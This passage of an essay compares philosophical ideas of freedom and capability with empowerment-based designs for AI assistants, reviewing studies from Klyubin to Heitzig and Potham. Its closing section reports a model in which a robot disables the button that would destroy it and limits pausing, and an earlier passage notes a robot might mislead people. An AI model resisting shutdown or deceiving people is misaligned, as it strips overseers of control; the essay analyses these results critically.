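The last ingredient, v, scores a life by the person's own considered goals, as distinct from passing preferences, u, such as what someone wants when drunk. It gives one number for each goal instead of a single total, because many people would deny that success at work can be converted into time with their children at a fixed rate. One life beats another only if it scores at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. M is the set of lives in Q that no other available life beats, so it contains the plans a person might have reason to choose.

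An interaction with an AI system, or with another person, is permissible only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. Q* is not empty afterward, so the person can still live above every threshold.
2. For every life that was in M, the person can still have one that is at least as good by every one of their goals.

If Q* was empty to begin with, the first condition can't apply, and London and Heidari require only that the interaction not make things worse.

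Adding a trivial option, such as a smart speaker that lets someone play music without picking up a phone, is a "weak" benefit. A benefit is "meaningful", and counts as assistance, if it improves the person's access to central capabilities or gives them something better than a life in M while leaving every other life in M available or replacing it with one at least as good. The formula for weak benefit is looser than London and Heidari probably intended. It requires only that the person can match every old option and prefers some option they have afterward to some option they had before. A broken speaker that changed nothing would meet this requirement, because its owner already preferred some options to others. The formula for advancing a person's life plans avoids this problem by comparing new lives with the best of the old ones.

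### A monitor in an older woman's flat

One of London and Heidari's recurring cases is an older adult whose relative installs a device that monitors her and reports to the relative. The numbers here are invented to illustrate how the model applies to this case. Suppose a woman's balance is getting worse and her son worries that she will fall. Her goals are privacy and time with friends. Safety is the only central capability in doubt, and its threshold is 2. Each cell gives her scores for privacy, friends and safety, in that order.

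| Possible life | No device | Son's monitor | Her own pendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| in her flat, staying in after dark | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 3 | 3, 1, 3 |
| in her flat, walking to friends after dark | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |
| in sheltered housing | 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 3 |
| in her son's spare room | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 |

With no device, Q contains all four lives and Q* contains three, because walking out after dark is below the safety threshold. M contains two lives, walking to friends and sheltered housing. Walking to friends beats staying in and the spare room, but neither life in M beats the other, because one offers more privacy and the other more company.

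So one of her two best lives is unsafe. London and Heidari think that respecting people generally means letting them choose such a life, provided they have a real chance to live safely instead, as she does. They make an exception for extreme risks, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, which a society may have grounds to prohibit.

The son's monitor sends him a record of her movements, and she can't turn it off. All four lives now meet the safety threshold, so the first condition holds. But she no longer has an option that gives her both a 3 for privacy and at least a 2 for friends, so the second condition fails and the monitor is impermissible. The monitor also makes sheltered housing her best remaining life, so it might lead her to leave the flat where her son hoped to keep her safe.

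The pendant calls a neighbour only when she presses it. Knowing that she can get help, she stays out later with her friends. That life is at least as good as any she had before, so the pendant counts as assistance.

If she can reliably choose among the four lives, her empowerment is 2 bits in every column, because neither device changes how many distinguishable lives she has. If her son rented his spare room to a lodger, she would have three lives and her empowerment would fall to 1.58 bits. But both of London and Heidari's conditions would hold, because living in that room was never one of her best lives.

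### Paternalism, exploitation and domination

The son acts paternalistically, since he restricts his mother for her own good. London and Heidari think this is sometimes justified. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them, deep in conversation, steps onto a train going the wrong way, and the other drags them off it. They count this as help because it meets four conditions:

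- The friend knows what the passenger would choose if well informed.
- The passenger is unaware of a fact that would change their choice.
- There is no time to tell them.
- Being dragged off a train is a smaller burden than what it prevents.

The son fails at least two of these tests, because his mother knows about the risk of falling and he has plenty of time to talk to her. If she installed software to cut off scam callers because she knew she was easily taken in, the software could pass all four. An assistant that kept the smoker's car keys at the smoker's request could also pass them all.

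The same monitor can involve other wrongs. If the son threatens to stop doing her shopping unless she accepts it, he coerces her, and if he hides how much it records, he deceives her. A manufacturer that sells her recordings for profit, without regard for her plans, exploits her. London and Heidari treat unjustified paternalism and exploitation as kinds of domination, in which one party has enough power over another's information or circumstances to get them to do what it wants, whatever they value. Someone who assists her, by contrast, takes up her goals because they are hers.

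The mathematics doesn't draw all of these useful distinctions. Q, Q* and v don't include motives, so the calculation shows that the monitor makes her life worse by her own standards, but not whether her son or the manufacturer stood to gain. Exploitation can even add an option, as it would if the manufacturer openly offered her a small discount for her recordings and she accepted. London and Heidari can still call an unfair bargain impermissible, because they follow Nussbaum in counting fair treatment as part of affiliation, so the bargain puts her below a threshold. But someone has to decide that the bargain is unfair before filling in r.

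A case from Sen exposes another gap. Natasha has decided to go out for the evening when authoritarian officials order her to do so. She does what she would have done anyway, but Sen thinks the officials have violated her freedom by forcing her. He calls this the "process" aspect of freedom and says that capabilities can't deal with it adequately. In London and Heidari's model, going out was the only life in M, it is still available, and it meets every threshold, so both conditions hold. The order counts as a loss only if the description of each life includes whether Natasha chose it, much as Sen distinguished fasting from having no food.

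Unused power is equally hard to detect. If the son could lock his mother's door remotely but never did, she could still live any life that was open to her before. Pettit would say she was already less free. London and Heidari's definition of domination might cover the son's power, but their two conditions compare what she can do before and after, and that hasn't changed. They present the conditions as necessary, not sufficient, so these cases don't contradict their account. But an assistant that checked only the two conditions would miss both cases.

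### Two kinds of work for a designer

London and Heidari offer their model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. They don't intend anyone to program it into a machine and automate compliance with it, and they expect serious ethical and technical obstacles to implementing it.

To calculate Q*, a machine would have to classify an evening of cards with friends as affiliation and an evening in a crowded waiting room as mostly not. Someone with the authority to do so would also have to decide how much affiliation is enough. To calculate M, the machine would need the woman's considered goals as input. An assistant that maximizes empowerment needs only a model of the situations a person can be in and how their actions lead from one to another, but it treats all those situations alike.

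Heitzig and Potham measure power by the goals a person can attain and prefer to avoid lists of capabilities. They object that such lists are hard to compile and require deep semantic understanding to use. The second objection is serious for a robot that tracks only the positions of boxes and doors.

This objection is weaker against a language model. *Who's in Charge?* used a model to rate conversations on such things as whether people were handing over their value judgments, and its ratings were usually close to a human's. Recognizing affiliation is probably no harder. A designer can also work from existing lists, such as Nussbaum's or the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which some capability researchers recommend as a starting point. Open-ended expansion requires judgments about meaning too. The ranking of the commuter's options depended on whether the designer recorded the colour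 of her car, so someone had to decide whether colour mattered.

This reply doesn't cover the weights and thresholds. A language model may be able to identify that the monitor somewhat reduces the woman's privacy and improves her safety, but that ability doesn't give it the authority to decide how much of one she should give up for the other.

Sen's point about zero weights also matters more for an optimizing machine than for a constitution. Citizens can notice that their constitution doesn't mention the internet and do something about it, but an assistant that maximized scores on ten capabilities would give up any amount of anything not on the list for a slight gain in something on it. So a list is safer as a floor than as a target. An assistant could refuse to push anyone below the floor and use its remaining time on what the person values, as London and Heidari suggest, or on widening their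 options when it doesn't know what they value. This design would keep much of what makes empowerment attractive, though it would still need the list to define the floor.

### Auditors and user-written goals

In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) have human auditors, rather than the machine, use the list. They define the ethical side of an AI tool as its effect on central capabilities, and they apply the idea to auditing medical AI. They share Nussbaum's view that more capability isn't always better, since being able to become a hitman does nothing for human flourishing. An auditor first works out which central capabilities a tool might affect, then examines the conversion factors, because the same tool can help in one place and not in another.

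This doesn't require software to understand affiliation. But Ratti and Graves say that Nussbaum's thresholds are unclear, and an auditor will need to know them to assess a tool that makes patients' health slightly better and their privacy slightly worse.

In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose more broadly that developers build AI systems that support flourishing as well as prevent harm. By flourishing they mean such things as health, purpose, character and close relationships. They argue that most work on aligning AI with human aims tries to prevent harm, which leaves a large range of behaviour that is neither unsafe nor much use to anyone. They compare their proposal to the way psychologists, after decades of studying mental illness, began to study what makes lives go well. The paper is a research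 agenda and offers arguments and technical suggestions rather than evidence that such a system improves anyone's life.

They respond to the charge of paternalism by arguing that flourishing should be "user-authored". They contrast "consented guidance", in which a person authorizes an AI system to hold them to their own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. A person could also choose a system that only followed instructions. The smoker might choose guidance, and the person out for a pleasant drive might choose the system that follows instructions. Either choice would offer them more than an assistant maximizing empowerment could.

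But people who have come to want less may set themselves modest goals. The Bengali widows who didn't think of themselves as ill might not have asked for better health. Nussbaum's minimum set of capabilities would protect them, but only because other people decide what it includes.

### Who sets the threshold

Robeyns (2005), in *The Capability Approach*, finds democratic weaknesses on both sides of the older debate. Sen leaves the selection of capabilities to public reasoning, but doesn't explain how the discussion would work or what would make it fair to people with little power. Nussbaum's list was drawn up less democratically, and its items are so general that an undemocratic local government could specify them badly. Byskov (2017), in *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, thinks it is a mistake to make philosophers and the public compete over who selects capabilities.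 That seems right about the method, since the public can object to what philosophers propose, but somebody still has to decide when they disagree.

With AI assistants, the decision could easily fall to a company. Laukkonen and colleagues note that more than a billion people use AI systems each month. A government that misjudges a threshold affects one country, and voters may be able to remove it, whereas a developer could apply the same threshold in a hundred countries and change it overnight. Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one, and communities that can adapt systems to their own values. Sen's view also implies that outsiders should be able to see the list and challenge it, because a community can be wrong about its own members. Nussbaum would add that some items, such as women's equal standing, shouldn't depend on the community's consent.

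The older woman's case shows that the choice of safety threshold matters most to people who have stopped valuing what they could lose. If the threshold is raised from 2 to 3, only sheltered housing and her son's spare room still qualify when she has no device. A relative who made her give up the flat would then satisfy the first condition, but the second would still protect her because she values her privacy and her walks to see friends. Suppose, though, that she had been lonely and supervised for so long that she no longer cared about either, and said the spare room suited her as well as anywhere. If the assistant took her word for it, the second condition would no longer protect her privacy or her walks, and whether she kept the flat could depend on a threshold someone else had chosen.

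## 2005 to 2026: from a measure of control to assistants that empower people

Designers of empowerment-based assistants hope to do without lists and thresholds. They took their measure from research on organisms and robots, where nobody had to decide what people are entitled to. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced it in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*. They wanted a definition of success that would suit any creature or machine, because engineers usually had to write a new one for every task. One of their examples was the board game Othello, where players' strategy improved when they discovered the value of mobility, the number of moves open to a player.

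Because different actions can have the same result, Klyubin and colleagues counted only differences that the agent itself perceives. Turning a page with the left hand or the right reveals the same text, but the reader feels a different hand move, so the two actions count as different. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any effect. An animal that lives in the dark gains empowerment if it can produce a flash that it sees, even if the flash is useless.

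Of the ideas of freedom, this version is closest to ability, but it is narrower than Sen's agency freedom. If the wheelchair user campaigns for ramps in a town she is about to leave, and never hears whether the bus company fitted them, her success adds nothing to her empowerment.

### A robot that maximizes someone else's control

*Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* concerned an agent's own control. In 2017, *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* proposed that a robot could maximize a person's. Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, and Salge and Polani matched each law with a quantity in bits:

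- For protection, the robot maximizes the person's empowerment.
- For obedience, it maximizes "transfer empowerment", the information that the person's actions can carry to the robot's sensors.
- For self-preservation, it maximizes its own empowerment.

In one simulation, a laser beam bars a person's way, but the robot can safely block the beam with its body. If the person is close enough to walk past, their empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam. Their empowerment is low when the robot stands right beside them, because it is in their way. Raising the person's empowerment therefore involves both removing obstacles and staying out of the person's way.

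The person's empowerment is again a kind of ability. Transfer empowerment is closer to positive liberty, because it concerns who directs the machine, but it requires only that the machine respond consistently. A robot that always went left when its owner pointed right would score as well as one that went right. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn such a code and use it to give commands. They also expect one bit of human empowerment to be worth more than one bit of transfer empowerment, so they accept that equal amounts of control can differ in value.

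Their designer has other judgments to make. If the robot's model of a person records only where the person is, the robot will protect the person's mobility but not their view from the window. Salge and Polani say the choice of sensors strongly affects which human capacities the robot protects, and they suggest selecting sensors "associated with capabilities worth preserving". Choosing sensors this way in effect means drawing up a short list of valued capabilities. The designer also chooses how far ahead the robot looks. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead might stop someone from falling into a pit, but it would treat an environmental law only as a loss of options.

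The usual calculation also assumes that a person fixes a sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without reacting to anything. A driver who watches the road can reach places that a driver who planned every turn of the wheel beforehand could not. The calculation therefore understates the control of people who adjust their plans as they go, and adjusting plans is a large part of directing one's own life.

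Salge and Polani offered their simulations as proofs of principle and did not test the robot on people. They cite a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better with more empowerment. This is some evidence that control matters to people during a task, but it doesn't show that they want as much control as possible over everything.

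### Random actions and a lunar lander

To their knowledge, Du and colleagues were the first to test the idea with real users. They began with a simulated person trapped by blocks on a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see which square the person was trying to reach. It simulated 1,000 random futures and took the logarithm of the number of distinct results, much like the counting rule. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

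| Method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the square the person wanted to reach. The person then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no new information, so both stayed stuck. The empowerment assistant avoided this deadlock, but in the centre it took nearly twice as long as goal inference with a good list of candidate goals.

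The calculation was too slow for a test with people, so Du and colleagues replaced it with a faster one. From each situation, the software simulates ten sequences of random actions and measures the variance of the final positions, or how widely they spread. Variance and empowerment can rank situations differently. Eight equally likely rooms, spaced a metre apart along a corridor, have a variance of 5.25 square metres, while two rooms ten metres apart have a variance of 25. Variance therefore ranks the two rooms higher, but empowerment ranks the eight rooms higher, by 3 bits to 1. In this respect, variance resembles Bervoets and Gravel's diversity rule, which compares sets of options by their most different pair. Variance also rises if wind scatters the final positions, although nobody controls the wind. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

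Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a hard video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 50 rounds with each of two software copilots, without knowing how the copilots differed. Both copilots earned reward in training for landing at the right site, though neither could see where the site was. One also received a small bonus for the spread of positions the craft could reach. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot trained with the bonus and 17% with the other, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

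Performance improved, but it isn't clear whose freedom increased. The bonus depended on the craft's situation, so a steady craft would have earned the same bonus even if the copilot had ignored the player completely. The method that Du and colleagues adapted protects the player's role with a separate rule, which lets the copilot override only inputs it rates clearly worse than the best one.

The players also answered questions about control on a seven-point scale. The empowerment copilot averaged 4.7 on whether players had enough control over the craft, compared with 3.6 for the other copilot. On whether the copilot often overrode useful inputs, it averaged 4.5, compared with 5.35 for the other. Both differences favoured the empowerment copilot, but neither was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions, and twenty people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.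 Some players' comments suggested that the craft became steadier but harder to steer left and right.

When Du and colleagues increased the bonus too far, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. They attribute this to the copilot prioritizing stability too much. One might also expect hovering from a measure of what the craft could still do, because a landed craft can no longer fly anywhere else. In Taylor's terms, the copilot protected an opportunity by preventing the player from exercising it.

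### The polygon and the theorem

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaced random actions with the person's own behaviour and described effective empowerment geometrically. In a simple example, the corners of a triangle stand for certainly being in the kitchen, in the bedroom or on the street a little later. Each action the person can take is a point in the triangle, closer to a corner the more likely the action is to lead there. Together the points mark out a polygon, which the assistant tries to enlarge. If the street door is locked and trying it leaves the person in the kitchen, the polygon shrinks to the line between kitchen and bedroom. Unlocking the door restores the whole triangle.

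The paper equates mutual information with the distance from the person's average outcome to the farthest point of the polygon, where distance means how much two sets of probabilities differ. This is true of the original measure, which assumes the best possible mix of actions. For actual behaviour, mutual information is the average distance from the person's average outcome to the outcome of each action, weighted by how often the person takes that action. Someone who nearly always goes to the kitchen therefore has a low score even if the polygon is the whole triangle. Using actual behaviour moves the measure only partway from Taylor's opportunity concept toward his exercise concept, because the woman who taps "yes" to every suggestion can still score as well as someone who deliberates.

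To estimate the score, the assistant learns to predict the future both with and without knowing the person's latest action. It earns reward when knowing the action improves the prediction. Myers and colleagues tested this with simulated people in the grid world and in Overcooked, a game about cooking together in a small kitchen. In the most cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the new assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, 39 with one that inferred rewards and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. The new assistant also did best in two other kitchens, by smaller margins. But the inference method did worse than random actions in the cramped kitchen, so these results are little help in comparing effective empowerment with good goal inference.

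In one episode, the assistant did give the kind of help its designers had in mind. It waited for the simulated cook to choose a pot. The cook put an onion in an empty pot, although another was nearly full, and the assistant then added its own onion to the pot the cook had chosen.

Their theorem connects effective empowerment with how well people achieve their goals:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is effective empowerment, added up over time with less weight on later steps. J is the reward a person gets, averaged over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. β measures how strongly the person favours better actions over worse ones, and e is the constant, about 2.718. If β equals e, the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.2 when E is 0.04 and at least 0.3 when E is 0.09. It guarantees only a minimum, so an assistant could raise E from 0.04 to 0.09 while the actual average reward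 fell from 0.6 to 0.5.

The proof has two main steps. First, over a long enough horizon, a person's goal affects where they end up but no single action has much effect, so their actions carry no more information about the distant future than about the goal. Second, a person who finds every action equally good will pick at random, so actions reveal a goal only if some of them serve it better than others. High effective empowerment therefore means that the person gains something by choosing well. The method makes no guess about people's goals, but its justification depends on how much their actions reveal about those goals.

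The proof assumes that goals are evenly spread, meaning that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states of the world is equally likely. This is a strong claim about value. In the example of the wheelchair user with the coloured lamp, if each state combines a possible week with a lamp colour, the assumption implies that, on average, she cares as much about whether the lamp is red or blue as about whether she eats well or badly. Sen would reject that implication.

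Myers and colleagues note in an appendix that the argument also works for other distributions of goals, with a correction term that gives more weight to the states people are more likely to want. That would make the theorem more realistic, but somebody would have to supply the distribution. Basing it on what people usually want would preserve any wants that they had adapted to bad circumstances, while basing it on what they have reason to want would require the value judgments that goal-agnostic designers hoped to avoid.

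### Predictable code

Ellis and colleagues adapted the idea to language models with a method called Empower. It relies on the fact that writing predictable text gives a person little influence over what happens next. If everyone would write the same line at a certain point, you can't tell from it which program this person is writing, so an assistant might as well write it.

To build training examples, the software cuts a finished program at a random place. A language model estimates how likely the real continuation was, given only the text before the cut. The software keeps the longest stretch of the continuation whose probability stays above a chosen limit, and the assistant learns to write that stretch and then stop. The method needs only a collection of text, not user ratings. In the experiments, a language model also wrote the programs.

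This comes closest to autonomy as Raz described it, since it literally leaves the person part author of the work. But the method measures how predictable a piece of text is, not how much it matters. Whether a programmer calls a variable "total" or "result" is hard to predict and makes almost no difference. Storing a customer's full date of birth may be the obvious next line, yet a programmer who cares about privacy has a decision to make there. The mathematics shows that predictable text must carry little information about the future, but this is only half of what the designers want, because unpredictable text may also carry little.

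In the first set of experiments, another language model played the programmer, which could accept or reject each suggestion and then add a little code of its own. According to Ellis and colleagues, Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained in a more ordinary way, to copy the next stretch of a program whether or not it was predictable. That figure appears to come from the most favourable of six pairings of assistant and programmer, where success rose from 9.7% to 28.2%. Across all six, the average gain over the same kind of assistant was about 107%. Empower also beat the best alternative in every pairing, by between 10% and 151%. The abstract of the version published at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 leaves out the 192% figure.

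In the user study, 18 people each spent 25 minutes on a programming problem alone, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Empower and the other was an untrained language model limited to short suggestions. When asked which they would enjoy using more, 14 of the 18 (78%) chose Empower (p = 0.015). This p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to Empower if people had no preference. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles it to about 0.03.

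Participants accepted Empower's suggestions at a 31% higher rate than the rival's (8.08% versus 6.18%). Empower made 38% fewer suggestions (about 208 per person versus 333), so people accepted fewer of them in total, roughly 17 each instead of 21. This fits the aim of leaving more to the writer. But Empower's suggestions were about half as long, and people may have just liked being interrupted less. Only 61% found Empower's suggestions more relevant than the rival's, which could easily be chance.

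In the simulations, an assistant limited to even shorter suggestions solved fewer problems than Empower in every pairing, which is some reason to think that brevity isn't the whole explanation. However, the user study had a looser standard for predictability. A suggestion had to be at least 80% likely as a whole in the main simulations, but only about 6% likely (one in sixteen) in the user study. Ten pieces of text in a row, each about 76% likely, would just pass. Some of what the assistant wrote for people was therefore far from obvious.

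### What a test of freedom would need

These experiments show that empowerment-based methods can help people or simulated people land spacecraft, reach squares, serve food and write code, and that a small group of programmers liked the result. In each case the experimenters set the goal, and more control was good because it helped with that goal. The results therefore fit both the view that every option matters and the view that only worthwhile options do. A test that could distinguish these views would have to make an assistant choose between adding many trivial options and a few valuable ones.

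*Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (2026) proposes judging AI agents partly by how much more useful they become as the user puts in more effort. In simulated evaluations, leading agents often did poorly over many turns, partly because they didn't build up the user's understanding. This standard is better than judging the final output alone, since an assistant that makes no use of the person's effort would score poorly. But it still measures usefulness, so an agent could score well by helping with work the user never chose.

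The case of the retired man and his television suggests a more direct trial. Researchers could recruit several hundred people who need help leaving home and, before providing an assistant, ask each person which activities they have reason to value. Some will have given up hoping for much, so the researchers would also need a minimum list, such as seeing friends and leaving the house safely. They could then randomly assign each person an assistant that maximizes empowerment, one that infers goals well, or one that works toward an adequate range of options. After some months, they would check which of the valued activities each person could do. Counting only what people did would miss the options they had but declined, so some participants would need to try an unplanned outing to see whether it was possible.

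Testing autonomy would take different measurements. The assistants could occasionally make a suggestion that conflicts with what a person said they cared about, to see whether the person notices and refuses. Researchers could explain how an assistant had influenced a decision and ask whether the person still stood by it, which is close to Christman's test. They could also take the assistant away for a week and see whether people could still plan their days. A 15-minute session can't reveal a habit of tapping "yes", which may take months to form. People may also prefer an assistant only because it makes fewer and shorter suggestions, so at least one group should have a rival assistant whose suggestions are just as few and as short.

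The results might conflict. A man could gain a choir, a garden and visits to his sister, but still leave every decision about them to the assistant. A single score would hide this, so the researchers should separately report his options, how much he chose among them himself, and any options his sister lost. They would also have to publish their list of worthwhile activities before the trial began, so that participants could object to it.

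## Human power as attainable goals, and dependence on the machine that provides it

Du and colleagues judged their assistants by whether people reached a goal, although empowerment is defined without reference to goals. Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment cannot be clearly interpreted as an ability to attain goals, which they consider a key part of power. They propose a replacement measure that includes goals and is based on Sen's capability approach.

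A goal, in their sense, is a set of states that would each count as success for the person. For example, "having eaten dinner" includes every state in which the person has eaten, however the plates are arranged. The robot works with a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would act if they had each one, without knowing or guessing which goal the person has.

The robot first estimates how well the person could attain each goal g from the present state s:

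C_g(s) = 1 if s already fulfils g; otherwise γ × the average of C_g over the possible next states

If no further states can follow and the goal is unmet, C is 0. Because γ is slightly below 1, C is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced a little for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps scores 0.90. The robot then raises each score to a power ζ that is greater than 1, adds up the results over all the possible goals, and takes the logarithm:

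I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2. Leaving delay aside, a person who can be sure of attaining whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of power, which equals their empowerment.

The exponent makes the power measure favor reliability. Suppose one diner can order either soup or salad. Another must choose between two closed boxes, one holding soup or salad and the other curry or pie, with even odds in each. The first diner has two goals she can be sure of achieving, so her power is log₂(1² + 1²), or 1 bit. The second has four goals, each with a 50% chance if she picks the right box, so her power is log₂(4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits. Without the exponent, each would have 1 bit of power. Their empowerment is also 1 bit each, because the dish the second diner gets always reveals which box she chose.

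Heitzig and Potham derive most of this formula from assumptions about power. The logarithm, for example, follows from assuming that a person's power in two unrelated areas of life should add up. Their main argument for setting ζ to exactly 2 is symmetry. With ζ = 2, someone who can bring about any of k outcomes scores log₂ k, and someone who gets one of them at random, whatever they do, scores −log₂ k. Oddly, a prisoner whose guards pick her dinner at random from four dishes would then score 2 bits less than one who gets the same dish every night, although neither chooses her dinner and the first may enjoy the variety.

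The measure works well for the woman who stopped trying her locked street door. The robot considers what she would do if she wanted to go out, so her present lack of interest doesn't reduce the value of unlocking it. If she wrongly believes the door is locked, she wouldn't try it even if she wanted to leave, so telling her the truth increases her power. But these results depend on how the robot models her behaviour. Heitzig and Potham's sample model mixes deliberate choice with habit, and if a designer estimated her habits from thirty years indoors, the measure would again reflect her resignation.

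Heitzig and Potham (2025) report one small experiment in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. A simulated person on a grid wants to reach a square behind a locked door, and the robot doesn't know which square. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that software can learn from their measure of human power in a tiny world, but an assistant that maximized empowerment would also have had a reason to open the door.

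### Shorter menus and second thoughts

The two measures part ways when people make mistakes. Suppose the robot decides how many options to offer, and each option fulfils a different goal. The person usually picks the one they want but sometimes slips. The number β describes how careful they are. At β = 2, they are e², or about 7.4, times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. The more wrong options there are, the more chances they have to slip. Heitzig and Potham prove that the person's power is greatest when the number of options is about

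k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β and ζ both at 2, this comes to about six.

| Options offered | Chance of getting the one they want | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 64 | 10% | −0.50 bits | 6 bits |

A robot that followed this rule would not install 60 more television channels for the retired man if it thought he chose this carelessly. The best menu size depends heavily on numbers that are hard to estimate. It is about 19 options at β = 3, but only about three if β stays at 2 and ζ rises to 3. With six options, the person gets what they want only 60% of the time, and many people would prefer a shorter list. Real people also narrow a long list before choosing, which may be one reason experiments on choice overload found so little effect on average.

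Another result concerns a person who wants the robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong order one time in ten. The robot can act on the first order, or it can ask for confirmation and start again if the answers disagree. With γ at 0.99, acting at once gives each goal a score of 0.891. Asking once raises the score to 0.964, but asking twice lowers it to 0.958 because the extra delay reduces the score more than the extra accuracy raises it. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys. (The 2025 paper states that it asks twice, but the 2026 proof and the arithmetic support asking once.) According to Heitzig and Potham, an assistant that maximized empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment assumes that people make the best possible use of their actions.

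These are theorems about toy models. Neither paper reports a robot that shortened a menu or asked a real person to confirm an order.

### Every goal alike

Unlike Sen and Taylor, Heitzig and Potham adopt a neutrality axiom, which requires that a person's power depend only on how many goals they can attain at each level of reliability, not on which goals those are. So the wheelchair user's coloured lamp still raises her power score as much as it raised her empowerment.

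The preference for reliability can make this worse. Suppose a woman has a 0.5 chance of seeing a doctor today and a 0.6 chance of getting her lamp to turn blue. These goals add 0.5² + 0.6², or 0.61, to the sum inside the logarithm. If the robot works on the lamp instead of the appointment, and the chances become 0.2 and 0.9, the goals add 0.85. Her power by this measure has increased, although she is now much less likely to see a doctor.

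Taylor would say that the robot makes the same mistake as someone who counts a traffic light and a ban on worship as equal obstacles. Sen rejected neutrality too. As Pettit notes, Sen argued in a reply to Carter that how good it is to be free to choose between two things depends on how one values them. Heitzig and Potham take from Sen the idea that power is the ability to achieve things, but not his requirement that people have reason to value what they can achieve.

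The designer can reduce the problem by choosing which goals to list. Heitzig and Potham expect to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, which might include doctors and leave out most lamp colours. But they acknowledge that a list can distort the measure if some goals appear in many more variations than others. Their alternative is to count every possible state as a goal, but the result then depends on how finely the designer divides the states, as it did with the commuter's cars.

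They also suggest a compromise between their approach and the assistance game. The robot would start without knowing the person's goals, infer them from what the person does, and weight each goal by its probability. If it estimated that the woman was nine times as likely to want the doctor as the blue lamp, the original chances would be worth 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.36, or 0.261, and the altered ones only 0.117, so it would keep working on the appointment. Adjusting how fast the robot learns and unlearns would move it closer to a pure assistant or to a purely empowering one.

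This seems better than strict neutrality, but the weights describe what a person probably wants. If a Bengali widow had stopped complaining, the weight on her goal of seeing a doctor would gradually fall. Fast unlearning would protect her by keeping some weight on goals she shows no sign of having, though it would also keep some weight on the lamp. A designer who wanted to weight her goals by what she has reason to value would need something like Nussbaum's list.

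### A kind master

Even perfect weights would not reflect that the person has these abilities only because a machine keeps providing them. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which is older than Berlin's and unrelated to the American party, think this kind of dependence is itself a loss of freedom. Their standard example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. Such a slave may have a lot of negative liberty by Berlin's definition, but Pettit considers the slave unfree because the master could interfere at any moment and nobody could stop him.

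*Digital Domination* (2025) points out that a master may control a slave without doing anything, because the slave expects trouble if he displeases his master and so does what the master would like. Pettit extends the argument about the prisoner who comes to like prison. If the goodwill of the powerful were enough for freedom, people could free themselves by learning to flatter their masters, or by no longer minding that they had to, which Pettit finds just as absurd.

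On this view, whether interference dominates people depends on who controls the power to interfere. A tax collector interferes with citizens, but they remain free if they control the government well enough that it has to serve their avowed interests.

Heitzig and Potham's measure can't distinguish having a kind master from having no master, because they assume that a person's ability to attain a goal depends only on how probable different courses of events are. If the master is certain to let the slave do as he likes, every goal scores as high as it would if he had no master.

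The 2025 paper models people as planning for the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out, so the robot can increase their power by binding itself in advance, for example by labelling its buttons and committing to do what the labels say. A republican would welcome such commitments because they limit what the robot can do to people. But the robot chooses its own commitments, and Heitzig and Potham prove that in the simplest case it should commit to what it would have done anyway. The commitments make the robot more predictable, but people still have no say in them, like slaves whose master writes down his own rules and keeps them. The robot might also mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs would help them coordinate and so increase their total power. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for this.

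### The off switch as one more option

A person's control over the machine matters most when they want to stop it. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A person has y bits of power with the robot's help and x bits without it. Each enabled button adds one bit, because the person can then choose whether to press it. The robot assigns a probability to the person pressing each button.

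In most versions of this model, the robot disables the destroy button because destruction would end its help for good. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press either button too often or thinks they would lose too much power without its help. In the worked example, where y is 100 and x is 90, the robot allows pausing if the chance of a pause at each step is below about one in eleven.

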